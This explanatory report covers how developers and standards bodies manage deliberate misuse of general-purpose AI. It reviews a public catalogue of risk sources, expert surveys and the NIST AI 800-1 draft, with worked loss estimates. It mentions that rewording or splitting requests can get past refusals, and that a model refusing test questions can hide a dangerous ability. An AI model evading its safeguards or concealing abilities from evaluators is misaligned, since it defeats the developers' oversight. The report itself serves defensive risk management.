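# Misuse Risk Management in General-Purpose AI: Risk Sources, Mitigation Measures and Standards

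## What misuse means and how risk management describes it

General-purpose AI models can do many kinds of work, such as writing software, answering medical questions and producing images. People can also use these abilities to cause harm. Misuse risk management means anticipating this misuse, making it harder, and detecting it when it happens. The companies that build the models do most of this work, while governments, standards bodies and outside researchers write much of the guidance.

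*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives examples of misuse such as helping someone develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling cyberattacks, and generating child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, says that criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. The evidence on weapons is less direct. Several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological or chemical weapons, but this does not show that anyone had used a model to do so.

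The vocabulary of misuse risk management comes from product safety, corporate risk management and computer security, and people in these fields use some of the same words differently. "Misuse" and "risk" cause the most confusion.

### What makes a model general-purpose

Unlike a chess program, which is built for one known job, a general-purpose model may perform many tasks that its developers did not specifically build it for, such as translating a contract, debugging a program or explaining a laboratory method. Developers feed a neural network very large amounts of text, images or other data, and a training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers (its parameters) to improve its outputs. Nobody lists the model's functions beforehand.

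The European Union's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 3*) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products by other firms. Those tasks may all lie within one field. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) includes a biology model that both solves chemical synthesis equations and drafts treatment plans. American and British writers often say "foundation model" or "frontier model" for roughly the same thing. NIST's term "dual-use foundation model" is narrower, because the model must also perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. A model stays in that category even if its developer has added safeguards that block those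 tasks.

A model is one part of an AI system. ChatGPT, for instance, combines a model with a user interface and a filter that screens content. A developer can build protections against misuse into the model or into the software around it, but someone who obtains the model alone gets only the protections inside it.

Misuse of general-purpose AI is hard to foresee because the models have such a broad range of uses. The ordinary product safety method, set out in ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (Guide 51, 2014), is to identify a product's likely users, then its intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, then the hazards, and only then estimate the risk. This is manageable for a kettle, but almost anyone can use a general-purpose model for almost anything, so the list of uses has no natural end. NIST likewise notes that broad training lets other people apply a model in fields, and build it into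 systems, that the developer never considered.

It is also hard to predict which dangerous tasks a model will be able to help with. More training data, computing power or parameters often improve performance, but they are a poor basis for predicting these specific abilities. Useful and harmful abilities overlap. A model that writes functional code can help write malware, and one that summarises scientific papers might help someone plan an attack.

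Even with a capable model, causing harm often takes a chain of tasks. The model may help with only a few of them, and the others may require equipment, materials or a way to reach victims. A misuse pathway is this whole chain, from a person with a harmful aim, through the tasks the model makes easier, to the resulting injury or loss. NIST calls a written description of this pathway a "threat profile".

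### Three meanings of misuse

People can misuse an AI system in different senses of the word. Suppose a general chatbot can answer questions about medicines, but its provider's instructions rule out using it for medical advice. A user who asks it how to poison a relative without getting caught is trying to cause harm. A worried parent who asks how much of an adult painkiller to give a toddler means no harm but is going against the provider's instructions. A nurse who pastes patients' records into it to get a summary is breaking the hospital's rules.

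NIST defines misuse risk as the risk that someone will deliberately misuse a model to cause harm, and its guidelines exclude accidents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the same idea "malicious use". Because the definition depends on intent, it excludes a question asked with no intent to harm, even if the answer leads to serious harm.

Product-safety specialists instead define misuse relative to what the supplier intended. Under ISO/IEC's Guide 51, "reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour, including the behaviour of children, elderly people and people with disabilities. Designers should take such behaviour into account even when it involves ignoring the instructions. Article 3(13) of the AI Act defines the term similarly but adds that the unintended use may also result from interaction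 with other systems, including other AI systems. Neither definition specifies whether the user means harm, and a note in the draft European standard on AI risk management confirms that such misuse can be intentional or unintentional.

The nurse has broken an employer's rule, but this does not necessarily mean that anyone will be harmed or that the chatbot's provider would object. The closest term in the NIST draft is "unauthorized use", which means misusing legitimate access, for instance by violating a model's terms of service. Staff can also misuse a model to cause harm deliberately. NIST advises developers of very risky models to guard against their own employees and contractors, for example by logging what they do with a model or requiring more than one person to be present.

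The categories overlap, but none contains the others. The poisoner's request is both deliberate harm and reasonably foreseeable misuse, since it is easy to predict that somebody will try it. But a fraudster who translates a scam letter with a translation tool is arguably using the tool for its intended purpose, unless the provider's documents exclude such use. A company that checked only for departures from intended purpose could miss that case.

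The difference also affects which remedies make sense. A clear warning may be enough to stop the parent, but it won't stop the poisoner, so that case needs a safeguard that works even when someone tries to get past it. Hospital rules and training are the obvious remedy for the nurse. From here on, "misuse" alone means deliberate use to cause harm, and the product-safety term is always written in full as "reasonably foreseeable misuse".

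### Two definitions of risk

Guide 51 defines risk as a combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. The AI Act uses almost the same wording, and NIST's definition means the same thing. The probability depends on how exposed people are to the danger, whether a harmful event happens, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the damage. The definition doesn't specify how to combine probability and severity. People often multiply the two, but a developer may instead use a grid with probability levels such as "likely" along one side and severity levels such as "catastrophic" along the other.

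The Guide defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. This fairly physical definition fits a poisoning better than a fake sexual image, whose victim may suffer mainly humiliation and loss of privacy. Later writers use the term more broadly. Gipiškis and colleagues include negative social developments that bring loss to people, property and the environment, and European drafters add interference with fundamental rights.

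Corporate risk managers usually start from a different definition of risk. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the general standard numbered ISO 31000, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". An effect is any deviation from what the organisation expected, and it can be good, bad or both. An unexpectedly popular product is therefore a risk, as is a factory fire. Because the standard covers risk that organisations face, the relevant objectives are the organisation's own.

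The choice of definition can change how a misuse ranks against other risks. Suppose a company sells a coding assistant, and its analysts estimate a 2% annual chance that a criminal will use it to write ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) that shuts down a hospital and kills patients. Under Guide 51, the deaths make the severity so high that even a 2% chance puts this misuse near the top of the list. Suppose the company instead applies ISO 31000 with revenue and uninterrupted service as its only objectives. If a successful attack would cost it $1 million in legal fees, the expected loss is $20,000 a year. A 30% annual chance of an outage costing $2 million gives an expected loss of $600,000. The outage now appears thirty times as important, because the patients were not customers and their deaths count only through the company's legal fees.

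ISO 31000 does not require this result. The company could make "nobody dies because of our product" one of its objectives, and the standard's definition of a stakeholder includes anyone a decision can affect. The ransomware would then rank higher, but only because management chose a wider objective. Under Guide 51, harm to outsiders counts whatever the company's objectives are.

A note in ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023), which applies the ISO 31000 approach to AI, warns that the two definitions of risk often cause confusion. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft European standard, uses the product-safety definition and states that it is not for managing risk faced by organisations. That definition is hard to apply to rare, extreme misuse because it requires estimates of probability and severity, and there is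 little data to base them on.

### Risk sources, safeguards and what remains

A risk source is anything that can give rise to risk, alone or combined with something else. Product-safety standards use the word "hazard" for nearly the same thing. A model's skill at finding software flaws can be a risk source, and so can a person's decision or failure to act. Gipiškis and colleagues point out that a weak countermeasure can be one too. For example, if developers rely on a filter that misses reworded requests, the filter's weakness is a risk source.

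A mitigation measure is any step meant to lower risk. Safeguards are the mitigation measures that developers build into or around a model to prevent, detect or stop misuse. Examples include training the model to refuse harmful requests and running a separate program that screens what users ask. Other mitigation measures are not safeguards in this sense, such as releasing a model to a small group first or working with companies that make custom DNA so that they check orders for dangerous sequences.

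In January 2025, NIST described safeguards as often brittle, because models trained to decline a request would often comply when someone reframed it. A year later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that such attacks had become more difficult, though users could still sometimes succeed by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. Developers therefore tend to combine several safeguards, so that one may work where another fails.

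Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do with other tools. For example, if 1,000 novices try to write working malware, 50 might succeed with search engines and existing software, and 90 with a new model that has no safeguards. The marginal risk comes from the extra 40. "Uplift" is the usual word for the improvement in what people can do with the model's help. Marginal risk depends heavily on which tools are included in the baseline. If the baseline includes rival models already on sale, as in both the NIST draft and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, each new release may add only a little risk beyond the last while total risk keeps growing.

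Residual risk is the risk that remains once mitigation measures are in place. Suppose that 60 of the 1,000 novices succeed even with safeguards on. An estimate of marginal risk would include only the ten extra successes, while an estimate of total harm would include all 60. Some risk remains either way, and Guide 51 treats that as normal. It defines a product as safe if its residual risk is tolerable, meaning that people accept it in the given context based on society's current values.

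It is much less clear who should decide this for AI than for established products, where a technical standard may already contain a number that regulators accept. Gipiškis and colleagues argue that for general-purpose AI the judgement is partly moral, and that neither a developer's safety team nor its managers should make it alone. Developers largely do make it themselves, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that there is no established mechanism for checking their decisions before release.

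### The kinds of document

Advice and rules on misuse come in several forms, with very different force.

| Kind of document | Who writes it | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogue | Usually researchers | No |
| Voluntary guideline | A public agency | No |
| Company framework | The developer itself | Mostly a promise by the company, though some laws now require parts of it |
| Management system standard | International committees of experts from national standards bodies | No, unless a contract or law requires it |
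| Harmonised standard | European standards bodies, at the European Commission's request | No, but following it brings a legal advantage |
| Code of practice | In the EU's case, independent experts in a process run by the Commission's AI Office | No; companies choose whether to sign |
| Law | A legislature | Yes |

A catalogue is a reference list, while a guideline recommends a course of action. The catalogue by Gipiškis and colleagues describes risk sources and measures but contains no instructions on when to use a measure. Gipiškis and colleagues put the entries in the public domain so that drafters of standards could copy them. NIST's guideline is still a draft. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* records that the consultation on the second version closed in March 2025 and lists no final version.

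Company frameworks come mainly from frontier developers, the firms that train the most capable models. They typically consist of if-then commitments, in which the company will apply certain protections if a model reaches a certain level of ability. Twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025.

A management system standard sets out how an organisation should run its processes, including who is responsible for each one and how often they review it. It does not specify how a product must perform. ISO/IEC 42001 is the main such standard for AI, and an outside auditor can certify a company against it. ISO 31000 and its AI companion contain only guidance, so companies cannot be certified against them.

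Under EU product law, a company that follows a harmonised standard gets a "presumption of conformity" once the EU has cited the standard in its Official Journal. This means the authorities start by assuming that the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Companies may comply in other ways, but they then have to show that their approach meets the requirements. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing the AI risk management standard to serve as a harmonised standard. In May 2026 it was still a draft out for comment, so following it did not yet give a company this presumption.

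The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI plays a similar supporting role for model developers. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Companies that decline to sign must still comply with the AI Act, whose provisions on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*.

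## A public catalogue of risk sources and mitigation measures

In October 2024 the AI Standards Lab, a research group that drafts text for AI standards, released the catalogue by Gipiškis and colleagues. The six authors searched the research literature for ways general-purpose AI can lead to harm and for steps that might reduce it, then described each one in a short, self-contained passage. They require no credit and avoided wording copyrighted by others, to make the entries easy to copy into standards. Good Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, lists a $200,000 grant to the lab for work on standards and risk management.

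### What an entry contains

Every entry has a label ("risk source" or "risk management measure"), a title, and a description in the style of a dictionary or an introductory textbook. One measure is to limit the speed of a data centre's external connections. This helps protect a model's parameters, or weights, because a thief has to copy them out. If the weights take up one terabyte, copying them takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, but more than nine days at 10 megabits per second, which gives staff time to notice. The limit only works if it covers every outgoing connection from every place where the developer stores the weights.

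A law on the same subject would also have to settle which developers need such a limit and how slow the connection should be. Gipiškis and colleagues deliberately left these questions out. They wanted to describe each measure separately from when to use it, so that regulators with different rules could use the same description. They also thought that developers, especially small ones, needed some freedom to choose. One company might strictly control who uses its model, while another might restrict the model's dangerous abilities and then publish the weights. The drawback is that the catalogue has no advice for companies on what to do first.

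Fifteen measures are also labelled "experimental". Published studies often show that these measures have some effect, but researchers still consider them unfinished or know little about their drawbacks. The label matters because safety laws often require companies to take account of the "state of the art". In its request for AI standards, the European Commission defined this as accepted good practice, which need not include research at an experimental stage. Gipiškis and colleagues count knowledge of every risk source in the catalogue as state of the art, but they do not count every measure. A regulator who agreed could expect a developer to know about a danger even if the only technical remedies were still experimental, as is the case with people retraining open-weight models for harmful purposes.

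### Where misuse appears

The entries fall into seven areas: model development, evaluation, attacks and failures, agency (systems that pursue a goal by acting on their surroundings), deployment, cybersecurity, and impacts on the world. Misuse has no area of its own, so a developer worried about cyberattacks would have to look under "attacks and failures" for tricks that get past a model's refusals, under "cybersecurity" for ways to control access, and under "impacts on the world" for the cyberattacks themselves.

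Several risk sources concern who can get hold of a model. The entry on "dual-use" technology, which people can use for good or harm, describes non-experts gaining powerful tools at very little cost. Someone could, for example, modify an openly available model for biological sequences so that it proposes proteins for making a toxin. Once a model's weights have been released publicly or leaked, the developer can no longer withdraw it. Giving more outside researchers and testers access makes leaks more likely and harder to trace.

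Other risk sources involve what people do with a model once they have it. An impersonator can send the model's output directly to a victim or use it to forge supporting documents. Good detection tools don't remove this risk if people have never heard of them or can't easily get them. Propagandists can easily produce disinformation tailored to particular groups, and extortionists can easily produce threats tailored to one person's vulnerabilities. The entries on hacking include scanning software for flaws and running known attacks on many computers at once.

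The catalogue also lists competitive pressure, although it involves no intent to harm. A company that fears losing the market may spend less time on safety testing and more on improving its model's capabilities. It may then release the model without knowing how easily people could misuse it.

Most established measures against misuse depend on the developer keeping the model's weights. Under "structured access", people use the model through a central access point, such as an API (a channel that lets other software send it requests), and never handle the weights. The developer can filter requests and answers automatically, add human reviewers, and cut off anyone who misuses the model. It can also start with a small group of users, which limits the damage if they find a serious problem. After release, staff can look for unexpected uses in API traffic, online forums and publications. For example,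 they might discover that a chatbot gives convincing medical advice that nobody has checked for accuracy.

Gipiškis and colleagues do not match each risk source with a mitigation measure. Their lists of attacks on models, societal harms, cyberattacks and weapons contain no measures, so matching these risks with measures takes some judgement.

| Risk source | Closest measures in the catalogue | How well they match |
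|---|---|---|
| Non-experts gain access to dual-use technology | Structured access with filters; gradual release | Well, as long as the developer hosts the model |
| Someone leaks or steals the weights | Access controls; isolated computers; slow connections | Well before a leak; no good match afterwards |
| Someone retrains an open-weight model for harm | Tamper-resistant safeguards; training that makes harmful retraining costly | Experimental only |
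| Users get past a model's refusals | Training on hostile inputs; red-teaming; filters | Partly |
| Criminals get help with weapons or cyberattacks | Filters on requests and answers; monitoring | Partly, since rewording can defeat filters |
| Impersonation and deepfakes | Watermarks; records of a file's origin | No good match |
| Mass-produced or personalised disinformation | Watermarks; records of a file's origin; monitoring | No good match |
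| An institution uses AI for surveillance | Structured access | No good match |
| Competitive pressure | Staff and time reserved for risk work; independent auditors | No good match |
| A rival releases an equally capable model without restrictions | None | No good match |

Watermarks can help a newspaper check a photograph, but a fraudster can choose a tool that doesn't add them, and someone who gets a fake phone call has no file to examine. Structured access does little to limit surveillance by an institution that runs its own model. To counter competitive pressure, a company can reserve staff for risk work, but Gipiškis and colleagues themselves describe a persistent temptation to move those people to product development.

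The entry on rival releases is labelled a "risk management measure", apparently by mistake. It describes how malicious users could switch to an unrestricted model when other developers restrict theirs, which is a risk source. A standards committee that copied the entry without checking it would repeat the error.

Existing standards may cover some of what the catalogue lacks. Gipiškis and colleagues mostly left out measures already covered by ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC 23894 (the guidance that applies ISO 31000 to AI) and two information security standards. A company that relied on the catalogue alone could therefore miss some ordinary management and security measures. They don't give a reason for the omissions, but repeating those measures would have added little for committees that already had the standards. ISO also holds the copyright in its texts, so it would have been difficult to put close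 copies in the public domain.

### Why a weak measure counts as a risk source

Gipiškis and colleagues think that some of the greatest difficulties in risk assessment come from false negatives, where a company wrongly concludes that it has dealt with a risk. For example, the catalogue lists outside audits as a measure, but it also lists as risk sources auditors who have financial ties to the developer, lack the knowledge to test for a particular danger, or may not publish the problems they find. If audits appeared only as a measure, a company could hire an auditor and assume it had dealt with the risk. Someone who uses the whole list also has to ask how good the audit was.

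When a customer retrains a model on harmless data to make it better at a particular job, this alone can weaken the training that made it refuse dangerous requests. Tests can also miss a dangerous ability if the model refuses to answer the test questions, and a determined user might later get past those refusals.

A mitigation measure can help an attacker. For example, a robustness certificate is a proof that changes to an input, up to a certain size, will not change a model's answer. Existing methods mainly cover changes to the pixels of an image. Even if the proof is correct, an attacker who knows the certified size can narrow the search to slightly larger changes.

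### Later attempts to sort and rank measures

By 2025 there were many lists of mitigation measures, and they often used different words for the same thing or the same word for different things. "Red-teaming", for example, could refer to different tests run by different people. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George et al., 2025) tried to organise these measures. The researchers, mostly from MIT and the University of Queensland, extracted 831 measures from 13 documents, including 83 from the catalogue. They experimented with language models for the extraction, but the models sometimes invented, merged or skipped measures, so people did the final extraction.

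The resulting taxonomy has four categories and 23 subcategories. Operational processes, such as testing and monitoring, account for 295 measures, governance for 248, transparency for 171, and technical and security measures for 101. The remaining 16, such as "avoiding hype", fit none of the categories. These figures show how often the 13 documents mention each kind of measure, not how useful it is, and several of the documents probably include versions of the same measure.

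The database's web page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How can we reduce the risks of AI?*, gives the same figure of 831 and calls the taxonomy a draft. Saeri and colleagues did not evaluate whether the measures work, what they cost or how they affect one another. Many of the source documents don't specify which risk a measure is for. The MIT AI Risk Initiative instructs AI assistants that use its data to keep measures separate from evidence about their effectiveness.

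One way to rank mitigation measures is to ask experts. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) invited 303 people to take a survey, and 76 completed it. Participants stated how far they agreed that each of 27 measures would effectively reduce each of four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors such as infrastructure; damage to democratic processes; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; and harmful bias. They also picked the ten measures they thought would work best together.

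The survey's eight priority measures scored well on both questions. The percentages below run from the risk type with the least agreement to the type with the most.

| Measure | Experts who agreed that it would reduce the risk |
|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Assessing risks before release | 70–86% |
| Protecting whistleblowers | 66–75% |
| Having outsiders assess how a company tests for dangerous abilities | 63–83% |
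| Having third parties audit the model before release | 62–87% |
| Setting up company bodies that focus on risk, such as board risk committees | 59–79% |
| Filtering inputs and outputs | 51–84% |
| Setting risk limits that trigger an immediate halt | 51–78% |

Almost two-thirds of participants included third-party audits in their ten measures, more than chose any other. But in their comments, participants raised some of the problems that Gipiškis and colleagues list as risk sources, including auditors who lack independence or expertise. The catalogue omits whistleblower protection, perhaps because it describes measures from the point of view of a company's safety engineers.

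The percentages measure agreement among experts. The 91% for incident reporting does not mean that it would reduce a risk by 91%, or even that 91% of the experts wanted companies to adopt it. Uuk and colleagues told the experts to assume that the law required each measure, companies carried it out well and a competent regulator oversaw it. These assumptions made the measures easier to compare but excluded many of the reasons they fail in practice, such as an auditor depending on the developer for its income.

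The sample was also small, and only six of the 76 participants worked in industry. About 12 specialised in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, but the results for those risks include everyone's ratings. People who worry more about AI may have been more willing to finish a long survey. The results are a reasonable guide to which measures deserve study first, but weak evidence for small differences in the ranking.

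A later and larger survey, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, is mainly about risks. It presents the judgements of more than 270 experts on how severe various harms could be, including in a scenario with "pragmatic mitigations". The results can help a developer decide which dangers to examine first, but they don't show whether money is better spent on filters or audits.

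### What a list can and cannot do

A catalogue is most useful as a checklist. Gipiškis and colleagues argue that a company that goes through a list of risk sources is much less likely to overlook one, and they recommend doing this alongside hiring experienced specialists. For example, a team about to release a voice model may already have thought about fake phone calls, but reading the entry on impersonation could prompt it to ask whether the company's other models could forge documents that make such calls believable. Gipiškis and colleagues warn that their list is incomplete and that any list based on it will be too.

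The catalogue gives strong and weak measures much the same prominence. Slow network connections and terms of service for downloadable models each get a short entry, although Gipiškis and colleagues note that such terms often do little to prevent unauthorised use. A company could appear thorough by adopting dozens of easy measures while skipping the few that would make a real difference. Deciding which measures matter requires an analysis of the particular model and its users.

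To show that a measure works, researchers can give testers the same harmful tasks with and without a filter, or compare the number of incidents before and after a company introduces one. A catalogue can cite results for particular safeguards, but it can't replace the studies themselves. Uuk and colleagues likewise call for data on incident rates, costs and safety outcomes.

Lists also go out of date. According to the catalogue's 2024 entry on weapons, current systems do not significantly help malicious users make them, though there are early signs of such help. In 2025, several developers added safeguards because they could not rule it out. The risk source is still worth listing, but a committee that copied the entry into a standard now would include an outdated assessment.

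### Whether standards bodies have used the text

So far there is no clear public evidence that any standard or code of practice contains text from the catalogue. This is hard to check, partly because people can copy the entries without crediting them. Work on European standards is also confidential while it is under way, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). CEN-CENELEC's draft risk standard is now public, so outsiders can compare its wording with the catalogue's. But similar definitions would be weak evidence of copying, because both documents follow the AI Act.

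The European standards may not be the most natural place for the catalogue's text. *Standard Setting* (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2023) explains that the Commission requested them for the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems. The catalogue, which Holtman also co-wrote, is mainly about general-purpose models. The EU's code of practice covers those models and is a closer fit.

The catalogue's influence on other lists is easier to trace. MIT's database includes 83 measures from it, and Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, has used MIT's taxonomy to help organise its own controls, according to a statement by its head of AI, Ian Eisenberg, on the MIT AI Risk Initiative website. Eisenberg was also the lead author of one of the 13 documents MIT used to build the taxonomy. Measures can therefore pass between lists, and even return to where they started, without anyone producing new evidence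 that they work.

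## The US draft guidelines on misuse risk, NIST AI 800-1

NIST AI 800-1, the US draft guideline on misuse, describes a procedure a company can use to decide which of the many possible measures its own model needs. NIST's AI Safety Institute published a first draft in July 2024 and a longer second draft in January 2025. The guideline is voluntary and mainly for the company that first trains a model, although the second draft also has advice for cloud providers, app stores and others who handle the model later.

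The second draft has seven objectives, which NIST divides into 20 practices. Each practice comes with recommendations and a list of records that would show whether the company followed it. A company can use a different practice if it explains why its choice works at least as well.

| Objective | What the company does | A record it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify potential misuse risk | Forecasts the model's abilities and works out who could misuse them | A risk assessment for each threat profile |
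| 2. Plan to manage misuse risk | Matches worrying abilities with mitigation measures and sets aside staff and time | Steps to take if the measures turn out to be inadequate |
| 3. Protect the model from unauthorised access, if necessary | Estimates the chance of theft and secures the weights | Results of authorised break-in attempts |
| 4. Measure misuse risk | Tests the model's abilities and attacks its safeguards | Test methods in enough detail for others to repeat them |
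| 5. Mitigate misuse risk before release | Adds safeguards, estimates the risk again and decides how to release the model | Reasons for judging the remaining risk acceptable |
| 6. Monitor and respond to misuse | Looks for misuse and rewards people who report flaws | A plan for handling incidents |
| 7. Disclose risk management practices | Publishes reports and shares information about incidents | A public transparency report |

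The steps overlap. Security and disclosure continue throughout a model's life, and a worrying test result can lead the company to revisit its original plan.

### Forecasting misuse before training

The first objective applies before training, when there is no model to test, so NIST recommends studying "proxy models", models already in use that may have similar abilities. For example, a developer planning a slightly larger version of a chatbot that has been on sale for a year can look at how often people misused the old chatbot, how much it helped them and how well its safeguards worked. The developer then adjusts for the differences between the two models and records how uncertain its forecast for the new one is. If a dangerous ability remains possible, the developer should consider testing more often during training and planning for stronger measures.

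These forecasts are least reliable when a new model differs greatly from earlier ones, which is also when developers most need them. The evidence from proxy models also leaves out any misuse that nobody detected.

Next, the developer writes threat profiles. In NIST's glossary, a profile has four parts, shown here with an invented example.

| Part of the profile | Example |
|---|---|
| Malicious task | Persuading small businesses to pay false invoices |
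| Threat actor | Fraudsters who write poorly in their victims' language |
| Way of using the model | Researching each business and writing messages that seem to come from its suppliers |
| Mechanism of harm | An employee believes the message and transfers the money |

In its instructions for writing profiles, NIST also asks developers to break the misuse into a chain of tasks and consider how much the model helps with each one. These fraudsters have to find targets, write to them, answer their questions and collect the money through bank accounts that police can't trace. A model could help a lot with the first three tasks but much less with the last. If they are already short of such accounts, better messages may not earn them much more.

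A developer may need several profiles for one ability. A criminal group and a government might both use a model to find software flaws, but the criminals may want a ransom and the government may want to spy. For chemical and biological weapons, NIST suggests considering an organised violent group, a trained scientist acting alone, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. The developer then considers which obstacles the model would remove for each of them. A model might explain a difficult laboratory technique, for example, but the user would still need a laboratory. Some obstacles are psychological, and a model that makes a complicated project look manageable could encourage someone to start.

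### Estimating marginal risk

For each profile, the developer estimates how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. The guideline covers marginal risk, so the estimate must account for what the same people can already do with other tools. For hacking, where attacks are frequent, NIST suggests starting from current losses and estimating how the model would change them. The model could let attackers make more attempts, help them succeed more often, or enable more people to attack.

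NIST gives an example of the first effect. If a model takes over a task that fills 20% of attackers' time, each attack takes only 80% as long, so they can carry out 25% more attacks (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25). If nothing else changes, losses also rise by 25%. The real effect could be smaller, because the extra targets may be harder to break into, or larger, because attacks that take less time may attract more attackers.

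The same approach works for fraud. In an example with invented numbers, 1,000 fraudsters each make ten attempts a year, and each success costs the victim $10,000. The model raises the success rate from 1% to 2%.

Yearly losses = fraudsters × attempts per fraudster × success rate × loss per success

| Situation | Successful frauds | Yearly losses | Losses added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 100 | $1.0 million | None |
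| Model without safeguards | 200 | $2.0 million | $1.0 million |
| Safeguards return 80% of attempts to the old success rate | 120 | $1.2 million | $0.2 million |
| Safeguards return 40% of attempts to the old success rate | 160 | $1.6 million | $0.6 million |

The marginal risk without safeguards is $1.0 million a year. With the better safeguards, 8,000 of the 10,000 attempts succeed at the old rate of 1%, which gives 80 successes. The other 2,000 succeed at 2%, which gives 40 more. Victims lose $1.2 million in total. They would lose $1.0 million if all 10,000 attempts succeeded at the old rate, so the residual marginal risk is $0.2 million. With the weaker safeguards, the residual marginal risk is $0.6 million.

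The arithmetic is easy, but nobody knows the inputs well.

| Input | Invented value | Why it is hard to know |
|---|---|---|
| Number of fraudsters | 1,000 | Criminals hide, and a cheap new tool may attract more of them |
| Attempts per fraudster | 10 a year | Most failed attempts go unreported, and automation may increase the number |
| Success rate without the model | 1% | It depends on the same unreported attempts |
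| Success rate with the model | 2% | Volunteers in an experiment may behave differently from real victims |
| Loss per success | $10,000 | Reported losses may leave out lost business, extra security costs and distress |
| Share of attempts that safeguards return to the old rate | 80% or 40% | Criminals may have more time than testers to find a way around the safeguards |

A mistake in one input can outweigh the effect of the safeguards. Suppose the model also lets each fraudster make 20 attempts instead of 10, and the better safeguards affect only the success rate. The fraudsters would then succeed 240 times and cause $2.4 million in losses. The residual marginal risk would be $1.4 million, more than the original estimate for a model with no safeguards.

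The added loss also depends on the baseline. If a rival model had already raised the success rate to 1.8%, the new model without safeguards would add only $0.2 million to the losses, even though fraud had nearly doubled since before either model existed.

For rare disasters, which may have no record of yearly losses to start from, NIST suggests multiplying the impact of the event by the increase in its likelihood, using case studies or several independent expert estimates. If an attack would cost $1 billion and a model raises its annual chance from 0.1% to 0.2%, the marginal risk is $1 million a year. If the experts put the new chance at 0.3% instead, the marginal risk would be $2 million a year. There might never be enough attacks to show which estimate was right.

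### Models that depend on secrecy

When planning mitigations, a developer has to consider what would happen if someone stole the model. Filters on a website don't apply to a stolen copy run elsewhere. If, in the fraud example, there were a one-in-four chance that all the fraudsters would get a copy without safeguards, the expected residual marginal risk would double from $0.2 million to $0.4 million a year.

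NIST recommends that a company develop a model that relies on confidentiality only when it has sufficiently reduced the risk of unauthorised access. If the company learns that the risk has increased, it should adjust or halt development until it has fixed the problem. This applies before release because someone could steal the weights during training. The recommended precautions include restricting which staff can access the weights, making it hard to copy out large amounts of data, and hiring people to try to break in.

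However, NIST doesn't specify how much protection is sufficient, so the company must decide. The rule is also of little use to developers that plan to publish their model weights, since they can't rely on keeping the weights secret.

### Testing the model and its safeguards

Once the model exists, the developer can replace some earlier forecasts with measurements. NIST recommends starting with tests that need few resources. If a model fails at tasks much easier than the misuse, it probably can't help much with the misuse. If it passes, the developer needs a harder test. Easy tests are already much less useful for chemical and biological risks, because leading models often match human experts on them.

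A more direct method is to give people a harmless task similar to the harmful one, with and without the model, and compare the results. NIST recommends paying particular attention to the best performers. If two people in a group of 50 improve enormously, the average may barely change, even though those two could matter most to the misuse risk.

Such studies are expensive, so a developer may instead compare its model with one that others have already studied. NIST's example of this seems to contain a slip. In it, model A has given people enough help to make a virus, and the developer concludes that model B is a manageable risk because it scores much lower on related questions. But model B could still be dangerous with a much lower score. The conclusion would make sense if model A had given too little help to matter, which may be what NIST meant.

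Developers should also try to get the best performance out of the model, for instance by improving the prompts, adding software tools or training it further. Otherwise they may underestimate what a determined criminal could do with it. Red teams then try to get past the safeguards. They should know at least as much about the system as an attacker would. If they have less time than an attacker, NIST suggests giving them extra access or an easier task, because a red team's failure after a week of ordinary access is weak evidence that a group with a year to try would also fail.

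### Choosing measures and leaving a margin

An appendix to the second draft lists six kinds of mitigation measure. NIST doesn't rank them and advises developers not to rely on any of them without evidence that it works.

| Kind of measure | Example | A limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Improve the model's training | Remove dangerous material from the training data | The model may still reach similar answers from related knowledge |
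| Detect and block attempted misuse | Screen requests and suspend accounts | A request for a fraudulent email can look like ordinary business |
| Limit access to the model's abilities | Offer the riskiest features only to trusted users | Customers who are allowed to retrain the model may weaken its refusals |
| Release the model in stages | Let security specialists find and fix software flaws first | Many organisations are slow to install fixes |
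| Work with others on real-world protections | Help other companies filter out fraud | The other companies have to cooperate |
| Stop developing the model | Delay development if other safeguards are not enough | A rival may continue |

NIST's heading for the last measure refers to stopping development, but the text below it mentions only significant changes to the plan, including a delay if necessary.

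After adding safeguards, the developer estimates the residual risk and decides whether to release the model. NIST suggests leaving a "margin of safety", partly because criminals will keep learning how to misuse the model after its release. In the fraud example, tests might show that the safeguards bring the success rate back down to its old level for 80% of attempts, leaving a residual marginal risk of $0.2 million. If the developer fears that this share will fall to 40% within a year, it could add a margin of $0.4 million, for a total of $0.6 million. A company willing to accept $0.5 million would release the model based on the test results alone, but not with the margin included. It could then improve the safeguards, do more testing or start with fewer users.

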